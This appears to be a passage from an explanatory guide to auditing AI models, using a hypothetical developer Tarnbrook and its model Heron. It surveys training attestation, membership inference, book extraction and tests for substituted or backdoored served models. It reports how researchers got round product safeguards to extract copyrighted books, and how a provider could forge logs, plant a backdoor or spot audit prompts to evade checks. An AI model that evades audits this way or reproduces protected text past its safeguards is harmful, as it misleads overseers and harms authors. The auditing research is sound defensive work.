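Hardware attestation is another way to stop the trainer from forging the record. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a prototype that uses a security chip found on most servers. The chip records a hash of the software on the machine, then ties hashes of the training data and code to a hash of the finished weights. An auditor who has the data can check that it matches the recorded hash.

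AICert covers only fine-tuning, and no outside party had audited it when Aguirre and Millet described it. They write that a verifier could use it to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but that AICert does not yet detect poisoned data. The certificate can therefore show only that nobody swapped the declared data.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to large language models by combining a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100 GPU that has its own protections. Training data is usually too big for protected memory, so the machine reads documents in random order from an ordinary disk, where a dishonest operator could change them. The system therefore hashes each document as it reads it and combines the hashes so that their order doesn't affect the result. The protections added less than 11 per cent to the running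 time of common operations.

Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the hardware and attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing. Both exclusions matter if Tarnbrook is the suspect and owns the data centre.

Older equipment is harder to use. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that most available protected environments run on ordinary processors, which are often too slow to train a large model. It proposes running the heavy calculations on an unprotected GPU while a small protected program repeats a random sample of them to check the results.

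### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data that lets anyone confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. Tarnbrook could use one to show that Heron's weights came from training on its committed dataset, while keeping both the weights and the dataset secret.

Such proofs are expensive to make. Allen and colleagues explain that training is much harder to prove than running a finished model because training takes far more calculation, often involves randomness, and makes each step depend on the one before. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit wrote that these techniques could not efficiently handle long training runs on models with billions of weights. Mauricio Baker and colleagues later estimated the overhead at about 500,000 times the cost of training. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

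Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, published in June 2026, argue that these estimates apply only to existing methods. Those methods prove every calculation, and they first convert the model's arithmetic into a form that differs from what GPUs actually compute. The June proposal would prove only a random sample of the calculations, in the GPUs' own arithmetic:

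1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash commitment to its dataset, starting weights and a detailed description of the training procedure.
2. The auditor picks random documents from the committed dataset, and the developer proves that it carried out one training step on them correctly.
3. During training, the GPUs hash selected intermediate results at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes as a chain.
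4. Devices belonging to the auditor, called network taps, record hashes of the traffic between the machines.
5. The auditor picks a random step and random numbers within it. The developer repeats the step from saved weights and proves that those numbers agree with the published hashes, the recorded traffic and the declared procedure.

The network taps are there because the developer produces all the other evidence. Without the taps, the developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never took place.

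Random sampling makes the proof much less work. If someone has altered 1 per cent of the numbers in the results, a check of 4,605 random ones will miss every altered number only about once in 10²⁰ attempts. That figure applies only to the results the auditor checks, so she still has to pick a step in which something went wrong, as with the 18 segments.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer's costs would rise by 2 to 10 per cent, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run for a model with 405 billion weights. Most of the increase comes from making the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order, so that repeating a step gives exactly the same result. Hashing accounts for another 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. Producing and checking the proofs would cost extra, which they expect to be a fraction of a per cent of the training budget.

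Nobody has built the system, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about three years. They list thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the part of training that calculates changes to the weights. Nobody has done this by their method for a model with even a million weights, and they say a fundamental obstacle to it would force them to redesign the whole scheme. The overhead estimate also depends on how the developer divides the model between GPUs. With one common arrangement, the existing settings for fixed-order addition cut communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent.

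The design covers only the first stage of training, and only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or models that use a fraction of their weights at a time. It would not cover Tarnbrook's fine-tuning either.

The June proposal therefore gives a good reason to doubt that the 500,000-fold figure is a permanent barrier, but its own figure of 2 to 10 per cent is a forecast. Later research has not closed the gap between the two figures. In October 2026, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still described proving a full training run as too computationally demanding to be practical for large language models. Its method instead proves how well a committed model predicts text that the auditor chooses. The main calculations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. Osei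 could use this method to confirm Heron's performance without seeing its weights, but not to find out which data produced them.

Nearly all of these methods also require the developer to prepare before or during training. Tarnbrook has already trained Heron, so if it kept no checkpoints, Osei can only look for traces of the data in the finished model.

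## Can an outsider tell from the finished model what it was trained on?

Suppose a novelist suspects that Tarnbrook trained Heron on her latest book. Tarnbrook won't show her the dataset or the training transcript, so she has only the book's text and access to Heron. If these were enough to tell whether Heron was trained on the book, she could expose an omission that Osei would not find in Tarnbrook's documents.

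### Membership inference

Membership inference means judging from a model's responses whether a given text was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, described the basic version and tried it on models from the commercial services of companies such as Google and Amazon. For a language model, a strong version goes like this:

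1. The novelist measures Heron's loss on a passage from her book, since models usually predict text they trained on a little better. To calculate the loss she needs the probability Heron gives each token, which not every service reveals.
2. She could simply pick a threshold, such as 3.0, and conclude that Heron trained on the passage if the loss is lower. But a passage full of clichés has a low loss in any model.
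3. To allow for that, she trains reference models that resemble Heron, some on data that includes the passage and some on data that doesn't.
4. She checks which group Heron's loss fits better.

Suppose the reference models trained on the passage have an average loss of 2.9 on it, those not trained on it average 3.1, and losses in both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. If Heron's loss is 2.92, that value is about five times as likely in the first group as in the second. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), one of the strongest known methods, uses this ratio.

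Researchers score such tests on models whose training data they know. They often report the AUC, which is the chance that a random training text gets a higher score than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUC covers every possible threshold, including ones that wrongly flag half of the outside texts, which is too many errors to support an accusation. Researchers therefore also report the share of training texts a test catches at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

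### Results on language models

Few researchers can afford to train reference models for a large language model, so for years nobody knew whether weak results came from weak methods. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion weights in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. When each model saw its data once, as is common in large training runs, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It reached 0.797 for a model that went through its data ten times. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA flagged most strongly for one model, 287 had not been in the training data.

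Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran the cleanest test so far. They used OLMo 2, an open model, because the Allen Institute for AI has published even the order of its training data. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training on the version with a billion weights, inserting one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The institute's own run used the same data apart from the inserted documents, so it served as a perfect reference model, which no real accuser would have.

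Even with that reference model, the AUC for documents the model had seen once was 0.767, and the test caught 3.8 per cent of them at a 1 per cent false positive rate. At these rates, if someone tested 100,000 documents and the developer had used 200 of them, the test would catch about eight and wrongly flag about a thousand. Without any reference model, the best method had an AUC of 0.566.

Some texts are much easier to detect than others. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of document, they detected 52 per cent of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5 per cent of scientific papers. Repetition also made papers easier to detect. They caught 6 per cent of papers that appeared once in the training data and about 79 per cent of those that appeared eight times, although the second figure is based on only about a hundred pairs. The novelist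 therefore has a better chance of detecting her book if pirate sites have copied it widely online.

Earlier results looked better because of how researchers chose the texts. The popular benchmark WikiMIA uses Wikipedia text from before 2017 as training data and text from after 2023 for comparison. Newer pages mention newer events, so a program can tell the groups apart without using the model. Banaei and colleagues cite work in which such programs beat the best published methods on several benchmarks.

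In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched texts from the training data with texts outside it on quality, date and vocabulary, until a program that saw only the words could tell them apart no better than chance. They then tried 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The best average AUC was 0.68. One of the simplest methods, which compares a text's loss with how much the text shrinks when compressed, was among those that reached this score. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups of texts, AUCs changed by up to 0.42.

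### The missing comparison

Better methods would not turn membership inference into proof, according to Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. To convince a judge, the novelist has to show that her test would rarely accuse an innocent developer:

false positive rate = probability that the test flags the book, if the model trained without it

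To estimate this, she would need many versions of Heron trained on everything except her book. She doesn't have Tarnbrook's data or code, and even a single training run would cost far too much.

She could run the test on other texts that Heron has certainly never seen, but that would measure how often the test wrongly flags those texts, not how likely it is to wrongly flag this one. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that, by a quirk of training, half of all models would predict well without having seen it. The true false positive rate for that text is 50 per cent. If the model predicts every other unseen text poorly, a check on those texts would put the rate at zero.

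Suitable comparison texts are also hard to find. Texts written after Heron's training differ from earlier ones in subject and style, as the Wikipedia benchmark showed. The novelist could compare texts from just before and just after the date when Tarnbrook stopped collecting, but this helps only with texts from around that date, and Tarnbrook may have copied her website years earlier.

An author could also compare how easily the model predicts her published book and her unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a book changes the rest of the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on the novels would still predict "Harry Potter" more easily than "Leo Osborne", because its training data included reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia.

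Banaei and colleagues found that training a model on scientific papers also made similar papers they had left out of training easier for it to predict. The log-probability of the left-out papers rose by an average of 0.042 per token, and training on a paper itself added a further 0.023. A test without closely matched comparison texts would mostly have detected training on the subject rather than on a particular paper.

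The argument is weaker for open models. Banaei and colleagues also tested a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and it kept 92 per cent of the perfect reference's advantage over guessing. But anyone with the data to train such a model can search that data for the book. For a closed model like Heron, only Tarnbrook could make the comparison.

Tarnbrook could also answer an accusation. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes a developer who undermines an auditor in court by showing that the auditor's test also flags similar texts that were never in the training data.

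A developer might even forge a training log, like those that can defeat Proof-of-Learning, in which other data replaces the disputed item. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* reports that this worked for at least 98.8 per cent of the items in a collection of handwritten digits and 87.8 per cent in a collection of small photographs, though not for very unusual items. The paper tested small image models, and nobody has shown that the method would work for a model of Heron's size. Tarnbrook could not do it if it had committed to its data and their order before training.

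### Marker texts

The novelist could have had much better evidence if she had prepared before publishing. Zhang and colleagues set out a test using a marker text, which researchers often call a canary:

1. She generates 1,000 random strings of the same length, such as "qT7mK2xw-518c".
2. She draws one at random and hides it in the code of the web page where she publishes her work. She keeps the other 999 secret.
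3. Once Heron is on sale, she measures its loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest.
4. If the published string comes first, she has a result with *p* = 0.001. Had Heron never trained on her page, each string would have been equally likely to be the one she published, so the chance of this result would be at most 1 in 1,000.

The false positive rate is at most *k*/*N* when she draws from *N* strings and accepts any rank up to *k*. With 1,000 strings, accepting any rank in the top ten would give a rate of at most 0.01. She doesn't need to know how other versions of Heron would behave, because the probability comes from her own random draw. If one of the strings were unusually easy for Heron to predict, it would mislead her only if she had drawn that one.

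The strings must be meaningless so that nobody quotes or discusses the published one. Tarnbrook could also object that she chose her list after looking at Heron's losses. She could answer this by publishing a hash commitment to the list and the draw in advance.

Marker texts can't help with a book that has already been published. A single string on one page may also leave too faint a trace to detect, and a developer that strips hidden code from web pages would remove it. A publisher with a lot of text could watermark it by having a language model write or reword it so that it slightly favours words from a secret random list. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which a watermark was detectable in a model even when only 5 per cent of its training text carried it.

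### Extracting long passages

The best evidence that a model was trained on an already published book is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. A match of a few words proves little, since many writers would continue "once upon a" in the same way. Each extra word multiplies the number of ways a passage could have gone, so a long match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) puts the accepted minimum length at 50 tokens, about 37 words.

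Shorter matches produce many false positives. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave the largest OLMo 2 model the start of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it completed them exactly. It reproduced the next ten tokens for 7.54 per cent of passages from its training data. For passages it had never seen, the test's false positive rate was 1.84 per cent, about a quarter as high. They recommend always running the same procedure on comparable texts from outside the training data:

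*p* = (1 + number of comparison texts that score at least as high) ÷ (*N* + 1)

With 999 comparison texts and none scoring as high as the novelist's passage, *p* is again 0.001. Unlike the marker test, this test depends on how well the comparison texts match the passage, so Zhang's objection still applies. It matters less for long passages because the differences in score are so large. For books in Llama 3.1 70B, a 50-token passage counted as memorised if the model's chance of producing it exceeded a threshold between 1 in 10²¹ and 1 in 10²⁷, depending on the book. Someone who can read the model's probabilities can therefore find memorised text that no practical amount of prompting would bring out.

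Extraction also works on some commercial products. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried it on four products in August and September 2025, counting only long, nearly exact passages.

| Model | Share of the first *Harry Potter* novel reproduced | Did they have to get round safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
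| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, and it refused to continue after the first chapter |

The test covered eleven books still in copyright, most of them chosen because an earlier study had found that Llama had memorised them heavily. Most attempts yielded 10 per cent of the book or less. A little-known novel would probably yield even less.

A long match shows that the text was in the training data, but not which copy. Heron could have learned a chapter from a pirated file, a licensed edition or a fan's website.

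*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports a more dramatic but disputed result from fine-tuning three commercial and open models to expand plot summaries into full text, and testing them on 81 copyrighted books. Its highest figures suggest that a model can reproduce 85 to 90 per cent of a book. Cooper, who also worked on the *Harry Potter* study, argues that the measurement behind those figures is invalid. It counts matches of only five words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt, and the summaries in the prompts already supply names, events and some of the wording. In 24 of the 243 tests, the method counted 20 to 51 per cent of the book as memorised, although no single attempt matched more than 20 consecutive words of its own excerpt.

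Cooper's objection is convincing because nobody ran the same procedure on books published after the models' training. The longest single passages, up to about 460 words, are still good evidence, and Cooper accepts them as genuine extraction. Cooper published the criticism because people planning lawsuits wanted to cite the disputed figures.

### What courts have made of it

More than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI and copyright are pending in the United States, according to Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026). They expect courts to hold that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

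Extraction has so far played a small part in the main American rulings. In June 2025, a California judge held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright. Two days later, another ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Ahmed and colleagues note that neither judge found compelling evidence that the models could reproduce the authors' books.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion because it had downloaded books from pirate sites, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) explains that the court treated keeping those copies in a library as separate from training on them. No test of the finished model could have shown where Anthropic got its copies.

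A German court went further in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, holding that both the text a model outputs and the text memorised inside it can infringe copyright. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026. In September, a US appeals court considered programmers' complaints that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot reproduces their code without its licence terms. National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules* (2026) reports that the court found the risk of reproduction enough to let them sue but rejected their claim about the missing terms. The court did not decide whether such output infringes copyright.

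The New York Times and other publishers are still waiting for a ruling on whether OpenAI's training was fair use. OpenAI asked for one on 4 September (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). By November, the judge had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026).

### Testing a whole collection

A newspaper with thousands of articles can pool weak evidence from each of them. The effect of training on one document is small compared with the random variation between documents, but averaging over *n* documents shrinks the variation by a factor of √*n*. If *d* is the average effect divided by its standard deviation, the number of matched pairs needed is roughly:

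*n* ≈ (2.49 ÷ *d*)²

The 2.49 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting real use with a 5 per cent false positive rate. Banaei and colleagues measured *d* at 0.71 with their perfect reference model, so the test requires about 13 pairs.

| Reference model | AUC for a single document | Matched pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| The same run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
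| The published model from before this training stage | 0.603 | 87 |

Pooling removes random variation, but it can't correct a bad comparison. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that the model had never seen with Stack Exchange posts that were also not used in training. In more than 99.9 per cent of trials, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data. Testing more papers would have made the false result look more certain.

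These tests can also fail if someone tries to defeat them. *DATABench* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine auditing methods against 17 ways of hiding the use of a dataset and five ways of making an unused one look used, and none of the methods held up well enough.

### Showing that data was not used

Developers often want to declare that a model was not trained on certain material, such as pirated books. Cooper and colleagues point out that failing to extract a text is not evidence that it was absent, because models memorise only some of their training data and reproduce even less on request. Hayes and colleagues studied LiRA, a test for whether a text was in the training data, and found that even the most extractable training text it correctly flagged would take more than 230,000 attempts to extract with 90 per cent confidence.

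A negative result from membership inference is nearly as weak for a single document. Suppose the novelist thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Heron trained on her book, and the test performs as well as it did with the perfect reference model. It then misses 96.2 per cent of training texts and correctly clears 99 per cent of the others. If it clears her book, the probability that Heron trained on it falls only to 49 per cent.

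A negative result can be more useful when the test covers a collection of documents. If a test on 13 matched pairs finds nothing, the same calculation lowers the probability that the model was trained on the collection from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent, and more pairs would lower it further. This assumes well-matched documents, a close reference model and a developer who has not tried to hide anything. An outsider testing Heron could not count on any of these.

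The claim "no pirated books" also covers every pirated book, so an outsider would have to test each one to check it. With a 1 per cent false positive rate, testing a million unused books would produce about 10,000 false alarms. A developer can support such a claim much better by committing to its dataset and proving that it trained on nothing else, which Tarnbrook didn't do.

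## Is the model being served the one that was declared?

The novelist tested Heron by sending text to Tarnbrook's service and assumed that Heron was answering. Osei has a file whose hash matches the one Tarnbrook published in March, but customers send their requests to a server, which could be running something else.

A provider can have ordinary commercial reasons to change the model. Heron's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Rounding each weight to 4 bits (quantisation) cuts this to 35 gigabytes. Heron then runs on fewer chips, but its answers may get worse. A provider can also send some requests to a smaller model and charge for the large one.

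Some changes are accidental. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and made its models put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

### Checking a model file

If Tarnbrook offered Heron's weights for download, anyone could compare the file's hash with the published one and check Tarnbrook's signature. The signature wouldn't cover the smaller, quantised copies that other people make and upload, though, because each is a different file with a different hash. Someone who knows the exact rounding procedure can repeat it on the original weights and compare hashes, but anyone else has to trust the uploader.

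A model file can also run harmful code on the computer that opens it. Many older models use pickle, a Python format for saving data that can include commands that run as the file loads. A scanner checks these commands without running them and flags any that a model shouldn't need, such as opening a network connection. It can miss a dangerous command that isn't on its list of commands to flag. The newer safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only numbers and their labels.

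Like a valid signature, a clean scan doesn't show how Heron behaves, because Heron's backdoor consists of ordinary weights rather than code.

### Comparing replies with a reference copy

A customer who sees only replies has a harder job. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so two honest copies of Heron would answer the same question in different words. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare many replies at once. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to disprove, is that the service gives every possible reply with the same probability as a reference copy. The test goes like this:

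1. Send the same prompts to the service and to the reference copy, several times each.
2. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same character.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sets of replies:

   distance = average matches within the reference replies + average matches within the service's replies − 2 × average matches between the two

4. Mix all the replies together, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance. Repeat this many times.
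5. Reject the null hypothesis if the real distance is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones.

If pairs of reference replies match at 12 positions on average, pairs from the service at 14, and mixed pairs at 9, the distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. For two identical models it would be close to zero.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected a range of alterations, including quantisation and watermarking, a median of 77.4 per cent of the time. It was much weaker at detecting the mild rounding from 32 bits to 16.

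Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, where an endpoint is one model served by one provider. Nine companies ran these endpoints, serving four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Gao's co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, and the paper declares that no provider saw the research before publication.

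A later method, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), needs only one reply per prompt from the service. The auditor ranks that reply among 100 replies from her own copy of the declared model. If the service is running the declared model, every rank is equally likely.

### Honest providers that fail the test

A service's replies can differ from the declared model's even when the provider has not substituted another model. Providers choose their own temperature, which controls how random the replies are, and may also penalise repeated words or add a system prompt. They rarely document any of this. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that existing tests compare the service with the model in a single configuration, so an honest change of settings looks like a substitution.

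*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests for substitution by comparing how often a model picks each of the software tools it can use, instead of examining the text it writes. The test caught every substitution in 630 pairs of models, but wrongly flagged 7 per cent of honest cases in which the provider had added a system prompt.

*API-TAIL* (2026) keeps to the text but allows for a range of honest settings. The auditor runs each reply through her own copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising it is:

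*z* = (surprise of the reply − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Here "surprise" is the loss summed over the reply's tokens. An unusual temperature shifts the scores of all the replies together, so the auditor picks the temperature that brings their total closest to zero. She then counts the replies that still have a *z* above 3, and flags the service if there are more than honest settings normally produce. A provider that sends a tenth of its requests to another model leaves a few very surprising replies among many normal ones.

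The false positive rate was never above 6.9 per cent on any of 26 honest endpoints. The table shows how often 200 requests, with replies of ordinary length, were enough to detect a provider that claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B but secretly used another model for some of them.

| Secret substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% |
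| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are the same model, so a test's success can depend on how the substitute is served as well as on which model it is. In trials with short replies, adapted versions of the Gao test and the rank-based test never detected a 10 per cent substitution when they had to allow for the same range of honest settings.

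### Recomputing a reply

If the auditor has the weights, she can check a reply token by token. Software commonly picks each token by giving every candidate a total:

total = model's score for the token + temperature × random number

The sampler picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can calculate the same totals and see which token the sampler should have picked.

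The match is imperfect because of the same rounding differences that prevent two training runs from ending in identical weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with the randomness turned off, produced 80 different replies. They therefore measure the gap between the winning total and the total of the token the provider returned. The gap is zero when the tokens agree, which happened more than 98 per cent of the time between copies run honestly. When rounding causes a mismatch, the gap is usually small.

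Averaged over 300 tokens, the gap distinguished 4-bit copies from faithful ones almost perfectly. Detecting smaller changes took thousands of tokens. A provider can fool a test based on average surprise by adjusting a compressed model's temperature until the averages match, but this did not work against the seeded test.

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero so they didn't need a random seed. Groq and SiliconFlow came close to the advertised model, while Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest provider could pass this check by running the advertised model only for requests at temperature zero.

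Osei could recompute Heron's replies if Tarnbrook gave her the seeds and the code that picks tokens, but customers can't because they don't have the weights. In principle, Tarnbrook could give them a zero-knowledge proof of each reply, but Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights. Hardware attestation is more practical, as long as a customer can verify that the attested machine is the one answering her.

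### Models with no reference copy

Without the weights, an auditor can use the developer's own service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) did this to check "shadow APIs", resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini cheaply or in countries where the developers don't sell them. It identified 17 such resellers used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints at three of the resellers.

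The researchers tested 24 endpoints with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a model a few carefully chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven endpoints looked like a model other than the one on sale. At two resellers, "GPT-5" looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On endpoints the researchers set up themselves, the tool missed 5 per cent of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of cases where the declared model was served, so false alarms are unlikely to explain all eleven mismatches.

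Passing the fingerprint test was less conclusive than failing it. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 83.82 per cent on Google's own service. The researchers could not tell why.

None of this helps with Heron, because the only reference would be the service under suspicion. Osei could compare replies saved now with replies from six months later, which would reveal a change in the service but not whether Tarnbrook was serving the declared model to begin with.

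### Tracing a model's descent

A company can also fine-tune someone else's model and sell it under a new name. An audit of the company's own data would then miss most of what shaped the model.

An auditor who has the weights of both the declared and the served model can subtract one set from the other. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, while models trained from different random starting points end up far apart, so a small difference is strong evidence that one model was derived from the other. Someone can hide this relationship by reordering the units inside each layer, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so the auditor has to match up the units before subtracting.

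An auditor who has only the model's outputs can use the fact that a fine-tuned model tends to answer much like its parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses this in a test that needs only black-box access. *Stemma* (2026) also needs only text from the suspect model, but it requires the parent's token scores and assumes that the provider is not trying to evade the test.

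Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, rely on the fact that models remember their latest training data best. They test whether the suspect model is better at predicting examples that came later in the parent's training. The parent's developer shuffled those examples at random, so an unrelated model has no reason to show this pattern. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the Pythia and OLMo models, the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. As with the novelist's marker text, the probability comes from a random draw, but only someone who kept a record of the training order can run the test.

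### Reflection 70B

In early September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the world's best open-source model and said he had made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B. VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ran the published weights and found that they scored no better than the older Llama 3 70B on MMLU. Shumer replied that the upload had damaged the weights. Artificial Analysis then tested a private service that he said ran the correct version. The model on that service performed much better, though not as well as he had claimed, and the testers could not verify which model it was.

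Some users suspected that the private service was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude, because its answers sometimes identified it as Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company supplied the training data and ran the service, denied this. Such answers are weak evidence of a model's identity, since a model trained on another model's output can learn to give that model's name.

In October, Chaudhary published weights, data and code, and blamed a bug in the scoring program for some of the inflated results. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) reports that the corrected score fell from 79.7 to 70.8 per cent on one mathematics benchmark but rose slightly on MMLU. Critics pointed out that he had had a month to train a new model. If the company had published a hash of the weights with the first scores, anyone could have checked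 whether the later files were the same ones, although the hash could not have shown what the private service was running.

### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

LMArena ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous replies they prefer. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 there, which put the model second. Willison's *Llama 4* reproduces the announcement, which attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". The version people could download was different and ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

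LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version wrote longer replies with more formatting and emoji. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the site in the month before the release.

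Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He also said he had almost nothing to do with the Llama project after the first version, so the rankings are better evidence than his account. Meta did disclose that the ranked version was experimental, but a reader who saw only its second place on the leaderboard would have expected the downloadable model to perform as well.

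### Recognised queries and small changes

All the output tests assume that the auditor gets the same service as everyone else. A provider could recognise specially constructed prompts and send only those to the genuine model, a risk raised in the rank-based study. Auditors can reduce this risk by copying questions from ordinary traffic and sending them from ordinary customer accounts.

Rare substitutions are hard to catch even if the provider doesn't recognise the auditor. If Tarnbrook sent one request in a thousand to another model, an auditor making 200 requests would have only an 18 per cent chance of getting a reply from that model.

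The most dangerous alteration might hardly affect ordinary replies. Gao and colleagues detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a model had trained on 1,000 examples in a single pass, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. But an attacker who adds a backdoor to Heron's weights could also train the altered copy to answer ordinary questions exactly as before. Osei could then compare thousands of replies without finding a difference, although the altered weights would have a different hash.

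## How can a declared system prompt be checked?

Osei can read the 900-word system prompt Tarnbrook gave her, but she can't tell from a customer's screen whether Heron received it before the customer's question. Tarnbrook may also have rewritten the prompt since this morning.

### The text that reaches the model

A service often assembles the full prompt from several parts each time a customer asks something. The developer's general instructions may come first, followed by the date, descriptions of tools such as web search, notes saved about this customer and documents the service has just retrieved. A developer may also test different wordings on two groups of customers. Two customers can therefore get different prompts on the same afternoon, and a hash of the 900 words covers only the part they share.

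More than one company may write the instructions a model receives. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes three layers of instructions, from the model's developer, the company that built a product on the model, and the user. The developer's instructions take priority, and the parties can't always see one another's.

Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, reports signs that OpenAI adds hidden text to GPT-5's prompts. In August 2025 he sent the model "current date" through OpenAI's API, with no system prompt, and it returned the correct date, which OpenAI had presumably added. When he supplied his own system prompt asking for French, GPT-5 gave the date in French.

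### Grok in 2025

On 14 May 2025 xAI's Grok chatbot began replying to unrelated questions on the social network X with posts about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. According to IT-Online, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change bypassed the company's review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

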